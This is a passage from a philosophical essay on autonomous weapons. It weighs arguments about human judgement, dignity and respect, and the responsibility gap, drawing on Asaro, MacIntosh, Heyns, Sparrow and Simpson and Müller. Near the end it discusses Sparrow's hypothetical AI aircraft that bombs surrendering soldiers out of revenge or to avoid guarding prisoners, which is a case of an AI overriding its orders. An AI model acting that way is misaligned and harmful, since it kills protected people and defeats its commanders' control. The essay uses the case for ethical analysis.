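Asaro's deeper disagreement with Anderson and Waxman is about whether the law requires human judgement or only lawful results. Anderson and Waxman regard human judgement as a means, although they state the rule of distinction in terms similar to Asaro's, as a duty of a combatant "using reasonable judgment in the circumstances". In their view, the purpose of the law is to protect civilians and reduce the harm of war, so if machines do this more reliably, armies should use them. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they wrote that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains".

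However, the law regulates how people decide as well as what happens. Suppose an officer shells a house without checking who is inside, and everyone there happens to be an enemy fighter. The officer has still broken the rule on precautions. This supports Asaro's argument only in part, because the officer's fault is that nobody checked, and the example leaves open whether a machine could have done the checking.

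The wording of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also partly supports Asaro. It places the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and its drafters surely had people in mind. That seems to require human judgement somewhere in the process, but it does not settle whether a person must judge each target just before the weapon fires. Asaro quotes Brian Burridge, a British air commander in the Iraq war, who wrote of an expectation that the person at the end of the chain "makes the last assessment". This shows how one senior officer understood the law at the time, but others may understand it differently. Lawyers were still arguing about the point years later. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's reply to three of his critics, lists the nature of humanitarian law among their disagreements.

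### Mines, shells and missiles

Asaro's premises might also prohibit too much. They clearly rule out ordinary anti-personnel mines, since nobody makes a judgement about the person who steps on one. Asaro can accept this, because he counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons and most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans them.

MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, thinks instead that mines are wrong because armies leave them active when they ought to reconsider, at the latest when the war ends. He would accept a mine that decayed into something harmless, especially if only enemy soldiers could come near it in the meantime. That last condition matters more than the decay, because a mine that decays after five years can still kill a child who steps on it in the first. But if only enemy soldiers can come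 near the mine, the officer who lays it knows that it will kill only people he may lawfully attack, and it is harder to explain what he has failed to judge.

Artillery is a more serious test of the argument. A gun crew fires at a crossroads fifteen kilometres away. The shell is in the air for most of a minute, and the crew can neither call it back nor see the people it kills. If everyone has a right that someone consider them individually before killing them, artillery routinely violates that right, as do missiles fired beyond sight. Asaro's wording sometimes suggests this reading, as when he requires an "informed and considered human decision regarding those lives". It would condemn nearly all modern warfare, which was not his aim.

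Asaro's argument is stronger if it requires somebody to judge each attack. A commander who orders artillery fire on a crossroads chooses the place and time because of what he knows about them. The shell makes no further selection and will land there whether the crossroads holds a tank or a school bus. MacIntosh objects that a weapon that strikes after seconds and one that strikes after years differ only in degree. This is true, but the difference matters because most of what the commander knew about the crossroads will still be true a minute later, and very little of it a year later.

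Weapons that destroy only incoming missiles are less of a problem because they normally kill nobody. Asaro would let negotiators debate whether to exempt missile defences and reactive armour, which explodes outwards to stop an incoming round.

### Has the commander already judged?

If it is enough for a human to judge each attack, the commander who activates an autonomous weapon may already have done so. Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to search four kilometres of desert road for rocket launchers for the next half hour. Her scouts report no civilians in the area, and she knows what the weapon will and will not attack. She has applied the rules of war to the facts as carefully as the artillery commander did.

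MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, defends such decisions against Asaro and others. Commanders already give orders that leave soldiers to decide whom to kill, and cannot say in advance who will die or when. He adds that the moment of activation may be when people think most clearly, and that someone who reconsiders at the last second may give in to confusion or squeamishness. Sometimes reconsidering is impossible, since nobody can stop a bullet just before it hits. A radio link for recalling a weapon also gives the enemy a way to take it over.

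The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks, because a soldier will judge the details a commander leaves open when the time comes. If she leaves them to a machine, no other person will judge them, so her own judgement at activation has to cover everything the weapon does. It may do so in the desert, but suppose a family drives into the area after twenty minutes with a long water tank on their truck, and the weapon mistakes the tank for a launcher. The officer has made no judgement about the family. MacIntosh accepts that a person should reconsider on learning that an attack will kill many more people than expected, but this only helps if someone is able to learn it and someone can recall the weapon.

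Someone has judged the attack when an autonomous weapon works within narrow limits that its commander understands, but not when the weapon searches a whole district for a week. Asaro's premises therefore do not justify a ban on all autonomous weapons, unless he adds a further reason for including the narrowly limited ones.

Anderson and Waxman describe how a robot scout might move in small steps from needing a soldier's approval, to leaving him only a veto, to asking permission only when it expects more than a certain amount of civilian harm. They ask at what point autonomy becomes impermissible. Asaro, answering an earlier version of their essay, complained that they treat a slippery slope as reassuring, as if small steps made a bad destination acceptable. He would draw the line where people stop deciding, case by case, whether to use lethal force. He could argue that such a clear line can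 be worth having even if it forbids some harmless uses, just as a speed limit applies on an empty road. But on that argument, the officer in the desert has broken a useful rule without violating anyone's right to life.

Anderson and Waxman doubt that any such rule would hold, because they expect the automation of weapons to continue regardless of treaties. Asaro replies that no technology is inevitable, and that the existence of a weapon doesn't make its use acceptable. Anderson and Waxman themselves note that the ban on poison gas has been very effective, which supports his reply.

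### Would machines serve the rule of law better?

MacIntosh shares Asaro's ideal of the rule of law but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that officials are supposed to apply the law's general principles impartially, but they are biased, tired and weak-willed. Robots could be free of these faults. People would still write the robots' instructions, but they could do it at leisure, with colleagues and outside groups checking for bias. MacIntosh imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that this side will take revenge on its old religious enemies. He suggests that the government might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself.

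Robots look good in this example partly because they are compared with a vengeful militia. The government could instead send disciplined troops or keep the weapons under remote control. The rule of law also requires more than impartiality. People must be able to challenge what officials do to them, which is what Asaro means by due process. Villagers facing a foreign government's robots would have nobody to appeal to.

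MacIntosh also weakens his case by conceding that someone who understands law knows it is sometimes right to break it, so a robot that obeyed blindly would not have understood what law is. A soldier might refuse a lawful order to fire on sleeping conscripts an hour before a ceasefire. A robot that only follows rules would fire, and one that could weigh the order and justify refusing it would need much of what makes a person a moral agent. MacIntosh wrote in 2014 that such a robot would differ from a person only in physical composition. Asaro's objection to "automated processes" may not apply to a robot like that, but armies are not buying such robots.

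MacIntosh could reply that nobody in an army needs a complete grasp of morality. Privates have different responsibilities from corporals, and the police enforce laws they may not change. A robot would only have to do one job as well as the fallible human who does it now. This is a fair point about many jobs, but even a private's job includes refusing a plainly criminal order, so it isn't purely mechanical.

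In his simplest argument, we choose between a bad person who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only someone who deserved it. Anyone would pick the robot, so he concludes that "meaningful moral control" matters, not human control. The example works because we know from the start which one will act rightly. Commanders do not know this, and Asaro's conditions would exclude the bad person anyway. Still, the example shows that human judgement cannot be the only thing that matters.

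MacIntosh's defence also depends on who has the weapons. He wrote in 2014 that he would "take it all back" if he did not expect their users to belong mostly to a just system that also tries to remove the grievances behind violence. He expected Western or Western-leaning states to have the weapons first and to use them responsibly. Russia's reported use of the V2U in Ukraine does not fit that expectation.

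### Which premise bears the most weight?

Asaro's argument depends most on the claim that only a person can carry out the duty of judgement. If a machine could do so, the rest of the argument would give no reason to keep a person in the decision. Critics can agree that the rules of war need interpretation, and that everyone has a right to such a judgement, and still say that a machine might interpret the rules. The premise that nobody has judged the attack matters less, because Asaro could repair it by limiting his conclusion to weapons with broad instructions.

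Anderson and Waxman say that people either accept a principle like this or don't, and they expect fewer people to accept it as driverless cars and robot surgeons prove safer than humans. That prediction may be right, but people can consistently trust machines with tasks in which death is an accident and still refuse to let them choose whom to kill. A car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task, whereas a weapon has succeeded when it kills its target. The target, unlike most surgical patients, has also not consented to anything.

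Asaro replies that the principle is already built into humanitarian law and due process. The case of the officer who shelled the house shows that how people decide does matter in law. But neither humanitarian law nor due process fully explains why a human must decide, and writers who appeal to the target's dignity have tried to supply the missing reason.

Asaro's position is hardest to defend if human judgement leads to more deaths even when soldiers have the advisory software he recommends. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks these soldiers would wrongly kill civilians four times, and the software alone would do so twice. Asaro would still leave the decision to the soldiers. Villagers near the fighting might reasonably prefer the machine, and it seems odd to protect their right to life with a rule that makes them more likely to die.

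Asaro could answer that fair trials also lead to deaths, because they free some murderers who kill again, and most people want fair trials anyway. But a fair trial makes the state less likely to punish an innocent person, whereas in this example human judgement makes an army more likely to kill one. The premise is therefore more convincing as a strong presumption than as an absolute rule. As long as nobody has good evidence that machines do better, the presumption is enough to oppose delegation. If strong evidence showed that machines did much better, Asaro would need a better reason than his article gives for letting the additional civilians die.

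## Dignity and respect for the person targeted

Asaro did not fully explain why a person must make the decision to kill even if a machine would judge equally well. Many opponents of autonomous weapons answer that such a machine would violate the target's dignity, the worth that people have simply because they are human. They mean different things by this. Some think it is an indignity in itself to be killed by a machine's decision. Others object that turning a person into sensor data treats him as an object. Some philosophers argue that attackers owe respect even to their enemies, and fail to show it when they send a robot to kill them.

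Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. They all apply to soldiers as well as civilians, and none depends on how often the machine makes mistakes.

### No hope of mercy

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, made the best-known case that death by machine is an indignity. In 2013, as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he told the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over life and death. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous force even if the weapon could comply with the law.

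Heyns's main reason is that the target cannot appeal to his enemy's humanity, or even hope that it will affect the decision. He compared "death by algorithm" to the way people get rid of pests. An engineer might program a drone to spare anyone who raises his hands, but this would not satisfy Heyns, because mercy also includes sparing an enemy whom the law allows a soldier to kill.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, adds that a machine cannot understand the value of a life because it is not alive, and that it lacks the compassion that makes many people reluctant to kill. Both points are true of today's weapons, but they are also true of a bullet. They matter only if the machine, unlike the bullet, makes a decision that someone ought to make with understanding and compassion.

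### A person as a data point

An autonomous weapon that attacks people has to recognise them by something its sensors can measure, such as heat, weight or shape. Human Rights Watch objects that the weapon's developers reduce future targets to data points long before any attack, so nobody considers the individual's life either then or when the weapon fires. Partly for this reason, the organisation wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, but only to regulate some of those that target objects.

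Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put the dignity argument first. They think the usual warning, that the machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, may become false as technology improves, as Asaro also warned. They also think it implies that machines may freely kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians. They argue that soldiers have dignity too, and that a machine that kills a soldier treats him as an object. They complain that diplomats neglect this argument. None of the ten guiding principles that the experts' group in Geneva listed in August 2018 mentioned human dignity.

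But soldiers also identify their enemies by a few outward signs, and uniforms exist for that purpose. People can also reduce a target to data without an autonomous weapon. An American intelligence source said of remotely piloted drone strikes that the people hunted were "just a 'selector' to an analyst".

Unlike a sensor with a fixed target profile, a person can notice something that the profile leaves out. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he did not fire because this man was visibly a fellow human being. The man fitted any reasonable target profile, and the law allowed Orwell to kill him. Such moments are probably rare, and they require the attacker to see the target, which often does not happen in modern war.

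### Sparrow's argument from respect

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks for an objection that would still hold if the weapons were accurate. He accepts that robots might identify targets more reliably than people do in restricted settings such as submarine warfare or combat between aircraft. His argument builds on a famous article by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, and its premises are roughly these:

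1. The rule of distinction rests on the respect that soldiers owe to each person, and not only on the aim of keeping deaths down.
2. Respect requires an attacker to aim his action at the other person "as a subject", which includes considering whether this is someone he may attack.
3. Only a moral agent, a being that can govern itself by moral principles, can relate to someone in this way.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no moral agent decides whether that target lives or dies.
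5. So anyone who uses autonomous weapons fails to respect the people they kill, however accurate the weapons are.

Nagel thinks people can respect each other even while trying to kill each other. A soldier who shoots a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing to him. If he shot the gunner's children to make the gunner stop, he would be using them to put pressure on their father, and they could rightly object that they had done nothing to him.

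Sparrow admits that the fourth premise treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, then the officer who launches it is the killer, and she can have the required relation to the people she intends to kill. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or someone who lays a mine. If these people can respect their targets, it is unclear why she cannot. Sparrow notes that the comparison may instead make readers uneasy about missiles and mines, although just war theorists have not decisively rejected all such weapons.

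He still partly accepts the idea of the robot as killer. He defines autonomous weapons as ones so complex that, even when they work perfectly, it is uncertain what they will attack and why. The more their makers praise the decisions these machines make, the harder it is to insist that the machines merely carry out someone's intentions. But he accepts that some of the weapons now planned will have no agency.

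The argument therefore needs a machine with enough agency to come between the commander and the target, but too little to respect the target. Sparrow suggests looking for machines whose behaviour we struggle to explain without attributing reasons to them. That does not seem sufficient, since people also explain a chess program's moves by attributing reasons to it, yet when a player secretly uses such a program in a tournament, we say that the player cheated.

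Sparrow's other argument works even if the robot is a tool. It starts from the law against mutilating corpses. The dead feel nothing, so mutilation is wrong because it expresses contempt. Convention partly determines which acts express contempt, and views on how to treat a body decently have differed between periods, but the duty not to show contempt is much more stable. Sparrow thinks most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin. If so, an officer who sends one disrespects her enemies, and states have good grounds for a ban.

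If the robot is the officer's tool, then she has chosen the whole robot as her weapon, not just the missile. People may reasonably object to that choice even if, as defenders of autonomous weapons often argue, a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether a robot, a drone pilot or a helicopter crew fires it.

Sparrow concedes that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of the weapons would like. One problem is that conventions change. If armies used autonomous weapons for thirty years and the public got used to them, the contempt might disappear, and the objection would then no longer apply. Another is that his evidence is a survey in which many people were hostile to the weapons. He thinks disrespect is the most plausible explanation of their answers, but some of them may simply have feared that the robots would malfunction.

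### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections. The first, which resembles Asaro's, is that moral judgement does not consist of rules that a programmer could write down. The second is that even if a machine always did what a good soldier would do, it would not be acting for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, or at least seeing some fact as counting in favour of the act, and Purves et al. hold that machines have no such attitudes.

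To show that reasons matter, they describe a racist who joins the army to kill members of a group he hates, but who kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who follows every rule and is unmoved by the deaths he causes. Most of us would not want an army to recruit such people deliberately, even if no more people died as a result. They argue that an army that buys autonomous weapons is doing something similar.

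The sociopath is a closer match for a machine than the racist is, since the racist disturbs us because of his hatred, and a machine has no hatred. But it is hard not to suspect that the sociopath will one day break the rules, and being told that he won't may not remove the suspicion.

Purves and colleagues use the example of mines to explain why the weapon needs reasons even if the commander has good ones. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, which an ordinary mine does not do, and it would choose without the right reasons. On their view, then, an improvement that saves children's lives raises a moral objection that the ordinary mine avoids. They accept this and think the improvement might still be worth it. Their objection always counts against using an autonomous weapon, but other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machine made far fewer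 mistakes than soldiers do.

### One soldier, four weapons

A good test of these arguments is to hold the victim fixed and vary the weapon. A soldier is guarding a fuel depot. He is a lawful target, and he dies instantly in each version of the story:

- A rifleman sees him through a telescopic sight and shoots.
- An officer far away fires a cruise missile at the depot.
- He steps on a mine that enemy engineers buried by the fence last month.
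- An officer sends an autonomous drone to search the district for two hours and kill armed people in his army's uniform, and it finds him.

| Question | Rifleman | Cruise missile | Mine | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could an enemy soldier see him and relent? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does a sensor reading about him trigger the attack? | No | No | Yes, his weight | Yes, his match with a profile |
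| Does a person aim at him in particular? | Yes | No, at the depot | No, at whoever comes | No, at whoever fits the profile |
| Does a machine pick him out from other people? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do people see the method as contemptuous? | Rarely | Some do | Many are uneasy about it | Many do, if Sparrow reads the survey correctly |

Only the rifleman offers the hope of mercy that Heyns valued, so that argument by itself would condemn the missile along with the drone. The objection to sensor data applies to both the drone and the mine. Rosert and Sauer could welcome that result, since most states have already banned anti-personnel mines, but they need a further argument to show that the drone is a new kind of wrong. If the drone is a tool, Nagel's relation of respect does not clearly distinguish it from the missile. The drone's commander even knows that the people she will kill will be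 armed and in uniform, while the missile may also kill a cleaner.

Unlike the mine, the drone picks its victim out from other people. The argument by Purves and colleagues depends on this feature, as does the version of Sparrow's argument that treats the robot as the killer. But the same feature makes the drone better than the mine, because the drone flies past the farmer and the delivery driver whom the mine would have killed. It is unclear why dying by a process that spares more people should be more insulting.

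One possible answer is that selection looks like a judgement about the person selected. A worker who loses his job because the factory burned down has had bad luck. If a program scored all the workers and dismissed him, he may well feel insulted, even though most of his colleagues kept their jobs, because he has received a judgement that no person made. This supports the dignity argument when a weapon infers from someone's movements that he is an insurgent. It is less persuasive for the guard at the depot, since targeting him for his uniform is hardly a judgement about him as an individual.

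Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, ran a similar test in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. If dignity comes from our capacity to govern our own lives, as Kant thought, then every weapon that kills people attacks it, autonomous or not. She then tried the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's conception, on which dignity is a high rank that all humans now share. That might explain why it is degrading to die by the decision of something lower than a human. But it also seems to imply that bacteria violate our dignity, which Pop finds absurd, and opponents of autonomous weapons do not usually appeal to rank.

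The example of the bacteria need not refute Waldron's conception. A man killed by a stray dog has suffered no indignity at anyone's hands, but guards who set dogs on a prisoner degrade him because they chose to use the dogs. If this is right, the indignity of the drone would come from the officer who sent it, as in Sparrow's argument from convention, and would depend on what people take her choice to express.

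### Is dignity too vague?

Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher as the main critic of these arguments. By her account, he complains that writers use "dignity" of the whole human species when it belongs only to individuals, stretch it until it covers all of morality, or use it merely to express revulsion. He prefers a short list of basic rights:

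- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt,
- to have a minimum of freedom,
- to receive help in severe need,
- to have a minimum quality of life, and
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

Birnbacher thinks autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who may live for months in dread of machines they cannot predict or escape. Remotely controlled drones and missiles can cause the same dread. He is less worried about soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to stay out of it. That reasoning is weak for conscripts, so if the guard at the depot is one, Birnbacher dismisses his case too quickly.

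Rosert and Sauer answer the charge that dignity is a vague idea by noting that the laws of war already rely on vague terms such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". That is fair up to a point. Lawyers can work with a vague term if they agree on the clear cases, as they do about bombing a school to kill one sentry, but they disagree about whether autonomous weapons violate dignity. *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* tries to make the idea more definite by drawing on *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic in which people are human through their relations with others, and concludes that robots with power over life and death are an affront to it. That explains why the absence of a human relation might matter, but there is hardly more of one between a gunner and the people an artillery shell kills.

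Amanda Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they violate human dignity. But she denies that they are unique in this, and advises opponents not to rest their case on dignity alone. She gives the example of KAIST, a South Korean university. After scientists threatened a boycott, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". The promise sounds good, but it is unclear whether it excludes all military research, only weapons without human control, or something else.

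Her advice is sensible, but technical progress could undermine the argument she finds most convincing. Like Noel Sharkey, she stresses what machines cannot recognise or understand, and she doubts that they ever will. If she is wrong about some weapons and targets, her argument fails in those cases, whereas an argument from dignity, however vague, would still apply.

### Would fewer wrongful deaths show more respect?

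A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that a weapon that wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers do would respect human dignity more, since wrongful killing is among the most complete violations of dignity. Human Rights Watch answers that dignity depends on the process behind a killing, so the dignity objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if they made no errors.

Sparrow objects to the comparison itself. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three, because we expect him not to negligently kill any. Sparrow is right about the soldier's excuse, but the argument does not help a commander choose between two forces when she expects either to cause some wrongful deaths.

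Some writers appeal to what the civilians want. Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because an army is in effect telling villagers to accept the robots or face its troops. He is right that the villagers' preference does not make the attack legitimate. But if the army will attack either way, overruling that preference in the name of dignity does not seem to show them more respect.

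It also matters whose dignity is at stake. The guard at the depot will be killed lawfully whichever weapon his enemy uses, so a ban on autonomous weapons can at most give him a less degrading death. Villagers killed by mistake because of the ban have a stronger complaint than he does, as they would if Asaro's rule led to their deaths. This may be why Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their own objection.

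### The people who use the weapons

Heyns thought that autonomous weapons also damage the dignity of those in whose name they kill, who give up the chance to make a moral decision. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, turn this into an argument about how armies behave. Arkin had hoped that robots without anger would commit fewer atrocities. Renic and Schwarz reply that much of the worst killing in history was cold and methodical, done by people who had sorted their victims into categories. In the Boer War, the British army organised its sweeps for guerrillas like a shooting party, with a weekly "bag". American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the body count, which encouraged troops to count anyone in peasant clothes as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz see some of the same processes in autonomous weapons and genocide, but do not claim that the two are morally equivalent.

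Renic and Schwarz take three of these processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied why ordinary people take part in massacres. Someone in authority approves the violence, routine leaves few occasions to ask moral questions, and the killers stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz argue that in an army with autonomous weapons, the computer acquires a kind of authority because officers defer to calculations they do not fully understand. One person labels the training images, another sets the threshold and a third launches the weapon, so nobody confronts the killing as a whole. The officer who launches it has little left to decide and comes to work as a component of the system.

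In all these historical examples, however, people did the killing, which shows that human involvement in the decision is a weak safeguard and that an army can dehumanise its soldiers without robots. Renic and Schwarz accept that people fail constantly, but insist that they at least have the capacity to stop. During the My Lai massacre, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. Nobody can intervene like this if no one is present at the attack. But their claim that autonomous weapons will make armies more callous is a prediction, and they offer no measurements comparing officers who launch such weapons with artillery crews or drone pilots.

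Riesen counted the same distance as a benefit to drone crews. Rosert and Sauer think a society needs some of its members to bear the burden of killing, and that it will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has a death on his conscience. Their view implies that a drone pilot should live with what she has done partly so that other people stay uneasy about war, which is a lot to ask of her, especially if the voters who sent her never hear about it.

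## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

When a machine hurts someone, people normally hold either its operator or its manufacturer responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates this choice with a candle. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, since everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man had no reason to expect it. A more complicated machine comes with a manual that explains what it will do, which gives the operator control over it. Matthias considers it unjust to hold people responsible unless they have this control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.

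Matthias argued that learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Suppose a Mars rover films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer wrote a sensible program, but the rover chose its route using records it made after landing. Matthias concluded that neither of them had enough control to be responsible, and he called such cases a responsibility gap. He expected more of them because a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, and because society would not give up such useful machines.

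But a programmer who knows that a machine will make errors has foreseen something important, even if she can't say which errors. Matthias considered this in a footnote about lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of the lifts run close to their best, that is no guarantee against errors, so the figure does not help to assign responsibility. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a company that sold lifts with a one in ten chance of falling could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones would fall.

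Engineers can also stop the learning before anyone uses the machine. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that engineers can analyse and test what a program has learned, much as they would any other product, but that its behaviour becomes unpredictable if it keeps learning in use. A weapon that revised its own targeting rules in the field would therefore create the widest responsibility gap, but an army can decline to buy one.

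### The aircraft and the surrendering soldiers

Three years after Matthias's paper, Sparrow based his case against autonomous weapons on a similar problem. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that it wants revenge for other robots the enemy has destroyed. It has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

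The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot justly bear responsibility for its choices.
3. Neither can the officer who sends it into battle.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The list of candidates leaves out the state that owns the aircraft, which lawyers have since proposed.

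Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that soldiers owe their enemies enough respect that someone should accept responsibility for killing them, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. A rule such as distinction also needs people to obey it. If nobody could identify the culprits, courts could not prosecute war crimes, and armies would have less reason to avoid committing them. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, and he counts anti-personnel mines among these weapons.

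If the designers warned the buyer that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed in 2007. But the aircraft in his example chooses its target, and its orders only influence that choice. He finds it less fair to blame the officer the more the aircraft really chooses for itself.

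The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow holds that only something people can punish can be responsible, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering could move people to pity, and make them feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. The army would then have lost its main reason for building it.

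Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions, which the adults who sent him do not control, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Autonomous weapons seem likely to be similar, since they will be too independent for their commanders to be responsible for what they do but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. An army could still punish the commander because it would be unjust to the dead if no one were held responsible, but it would risk treating her unjustly.

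### Who answers for a child soldier?

In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite conclusion from the example of child soldiers. They accept that children can cause deaths for which nobody is fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. The boys were too young to be fully responsible, and no adult was responsible if their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing.

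An army of children is different. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, which operated in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children, armed them and sent them to kill. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone, even if she is almost competent.

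By this reasoning, whoever armed the aircraft is responsible for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers. A machine that might kill prisoners out of revenge is not fit to carry bombs, and the senior officers and politicians who approved it should have known that. This is a good answer to the case as Sparrow describes it.

But Kony wanted unjust killings, and it is obvious that a learner cannot yet drive. Suppose instead that the aircraft had accepted every surrender in 10,000 realistic tests, then bombed the column because of a flaw the tests had not revealed. Arming it would not have been obviously negligent, so we could no longer use the comparison with child soldiers to decide whom to blame.

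### How many mistakes may a weapon make?

Simpson and Müller answer that in some cases nobody is to blame, and that this can be acceptable. They begin with the example of a bridge that collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge fell in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and strengthening it would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame.

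They use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a product must have. For some products, this can only be a rate. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show that anyone has done wrong, although the company may still owe that patient compensation.

A weapon might similarly be allowed to kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. The obvious objection is that the civilians have not agreed to this risk, and that an army may not protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto them. Simpson and Müller take this seriously and do not simply count deaths. They compare policies for reducing a risk that would otherwise kill 40 people in a population of 20 million:

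| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but a million people face five times the risk they faced before. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G if both were possible. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can work like G, because one side's soldiers leave the battlefield while the other side's civilians face less danger than they would from human troops. Nothing like H is available, since the civilians cannot leave the war. They conclude that an army may use these weapons only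 if the weapons endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as technology allows. Each civilian killed would still have had a right not to be killed, but nobody would be to blame for the death.

However, an average can hide a case like F. Suppose human troops would expose each of 1,000 villagers to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Autonomous weapons would reduce this to 1 in 10,000 for 950 of them. The other fifty are shepherds whose staffs look like rifles, and their chance of death would rise to 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths would fall from 1 to about 0.6, but the shepherds would be in ten times more danger. Simpson and Müller require a justification that each affected person could accept, so they should reject these weapons. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for shepherds, ambulance drivers, and anyone else the software tends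 to misidentify. The other condition, that the risk be as low as technology allows, would also rule out a weapon if soldiers using the same software killed fewer civilians.

Sparrow could reply that a mother whose son was killed while surrendering deserves more than a statistic. She does, but a family that loses someone to a stray shell is in much the same position. A tolerance level at least requires someone to choose the tolerated error rate, and that person can be made to defend it.

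### Does the commander lose control?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes contingent worries about these weapons, such as unchecked proliferation, from the claim that a responsibility gap makes the weapons wrong in principle. He objects to that claim by arguing that if a weapon makes genuine decisions, it is an agent and can be held responsible for them. If it doesn't, its apparent decisions only carry out what people decided earlier, and those people are responsible.

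Child soldiers suggest that Robillard's options leave out a case, since a child makes genuine decisions without being fully answerable for them. But today's weapons cannot set their own goals, as a child can, so his second option fits them well.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He thinks superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. In Sparrow's case, the officer could not control what the aircraft did once it found the column, but she could have prevented the encounter by keeping the aircraft on the ground or sending it somewhere that nobody was likely to surrender.

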